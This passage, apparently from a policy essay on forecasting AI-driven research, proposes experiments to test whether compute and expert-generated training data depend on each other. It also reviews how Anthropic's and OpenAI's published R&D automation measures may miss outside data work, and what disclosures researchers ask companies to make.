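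The most direct way to find a bottleneck is to provide more of one input and measure how much progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments, though they admit this would be expensive. Using AI workers instead of human ones would cost less. It would cost even less to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

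A company could test whether compute and human data depend on each other by giving some teams twice the usual compute, some twice the usual expert hours, and some both. Suppose a normal team improves a model by 10 points, a team with double compute by 12, a team with double data by 11, and a team with both by 18. Doubling both would then add 8 points, far more than the 3 points from adding the separate gains. In that case, forecasts in which compute or AI labour grows enormously while the supply of experts doesn't might overestimate progress. If the team with both improved the model by only 13 points, there would be little sign that the inputs depended on each other.

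Few companies have enough research teams to get a reliable result by randomising teams, so it would be easier to randomise weaknesses. A company could list 200 things its model does badly, have human experts spend time on a random half, leave the other half to AI, and compare how long the fixes take.

A similar experiment could test Reed's argument. A company could train three versions of one model to work in, say, insurance offices. One would get only public text and simulations, another would also get recordings of volunteers at work, and the third would do the job under supervision and learn from the results. If the recordings were nearly as useful as doing the job, Davidson's plan to collect workplace data in months would look realistic. If only the third version became competent, Reed would be right that AI has to learn by working in the economy. The company should repeat the test as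 its learning methods improve, because Davidson's claim is about the much better learner that an intelligence explosion would produce.

### Do companies' automation measures include data work?

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By August, Claude had reached this level for 26% of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February, but it had not reached full autonomy in any of the work measured.

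IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Neither Mint nor IT之家 names the categories, so it is unclear from their accounts whether building environments is one of them.

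The index probably includes some of that work, since Anthropic has advertised jobs for people to build environments in-house. It is more likely to omit work done outside the company. For example, a doctor who writes grading criteria for a supplier leaves few traces in Anthropic's Slack messages. If outside experts did a fifth of all the work behind a new model, and AI led none of that fifth, the true share led by AI would be about 21% instead of 26%. The index could then reach 100% while people still did a fifth of the work.

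Anthropic also reported that during one week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, as did about 12% of its compute for research done by AI. The company can evidently sort its compute by purpose, so it could presumably report how much goes to generating training data.

OpenAI, which has been developing what it calls an automated research intern, has published similar measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents broken down by researcher and by type of research task, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. The breakdown by type of task could show how much data work AI has taken over, but only if OpenAI counts that work separately. Experiments could speed up just because AI writes code quickly, even while the company still waits for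 experts.

### What researchers ask companies to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues make the more direct request about data, asking companies to publish what they spend on it. They suggest that suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI could provide partial estimates in the meantime. They also want to know how research spending divides between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. They ask for figures on the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the training compute of models since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They want companies to supply a price index alongside total research spending, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

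Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation. Their description of AI research includes generating and collecting datasets, but their proposed tracking of researchers' time has no category for this work. A week spent designing an environment might therefore be recorded as a week spent writing code. They acknowledge that their measure of compute efficiency can't separate better data from better algorithms.

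They also want companies to report how they divide compute between research activities, which would help here if generating data were one of the activities. Another proposed measure, compute as a share of all research spending, could mislead unless companies report data spending separately. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute, $1.5 billion on researchers and $0.5 billion on outside data. Compute's share is 80%. If data spending tripled, the share would fall to 73%, which would look like less automation even if AI had taken over more of the researchers' work.

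Companies could fix most of this by also reporting the hours and pay of outside data workers, the compute they use to generate data, and the time they take to repair weaknesses. They could leave out which skills they were buying data for, since that would reveal their plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor its published measures, and those evaluators could also check its records of data work.
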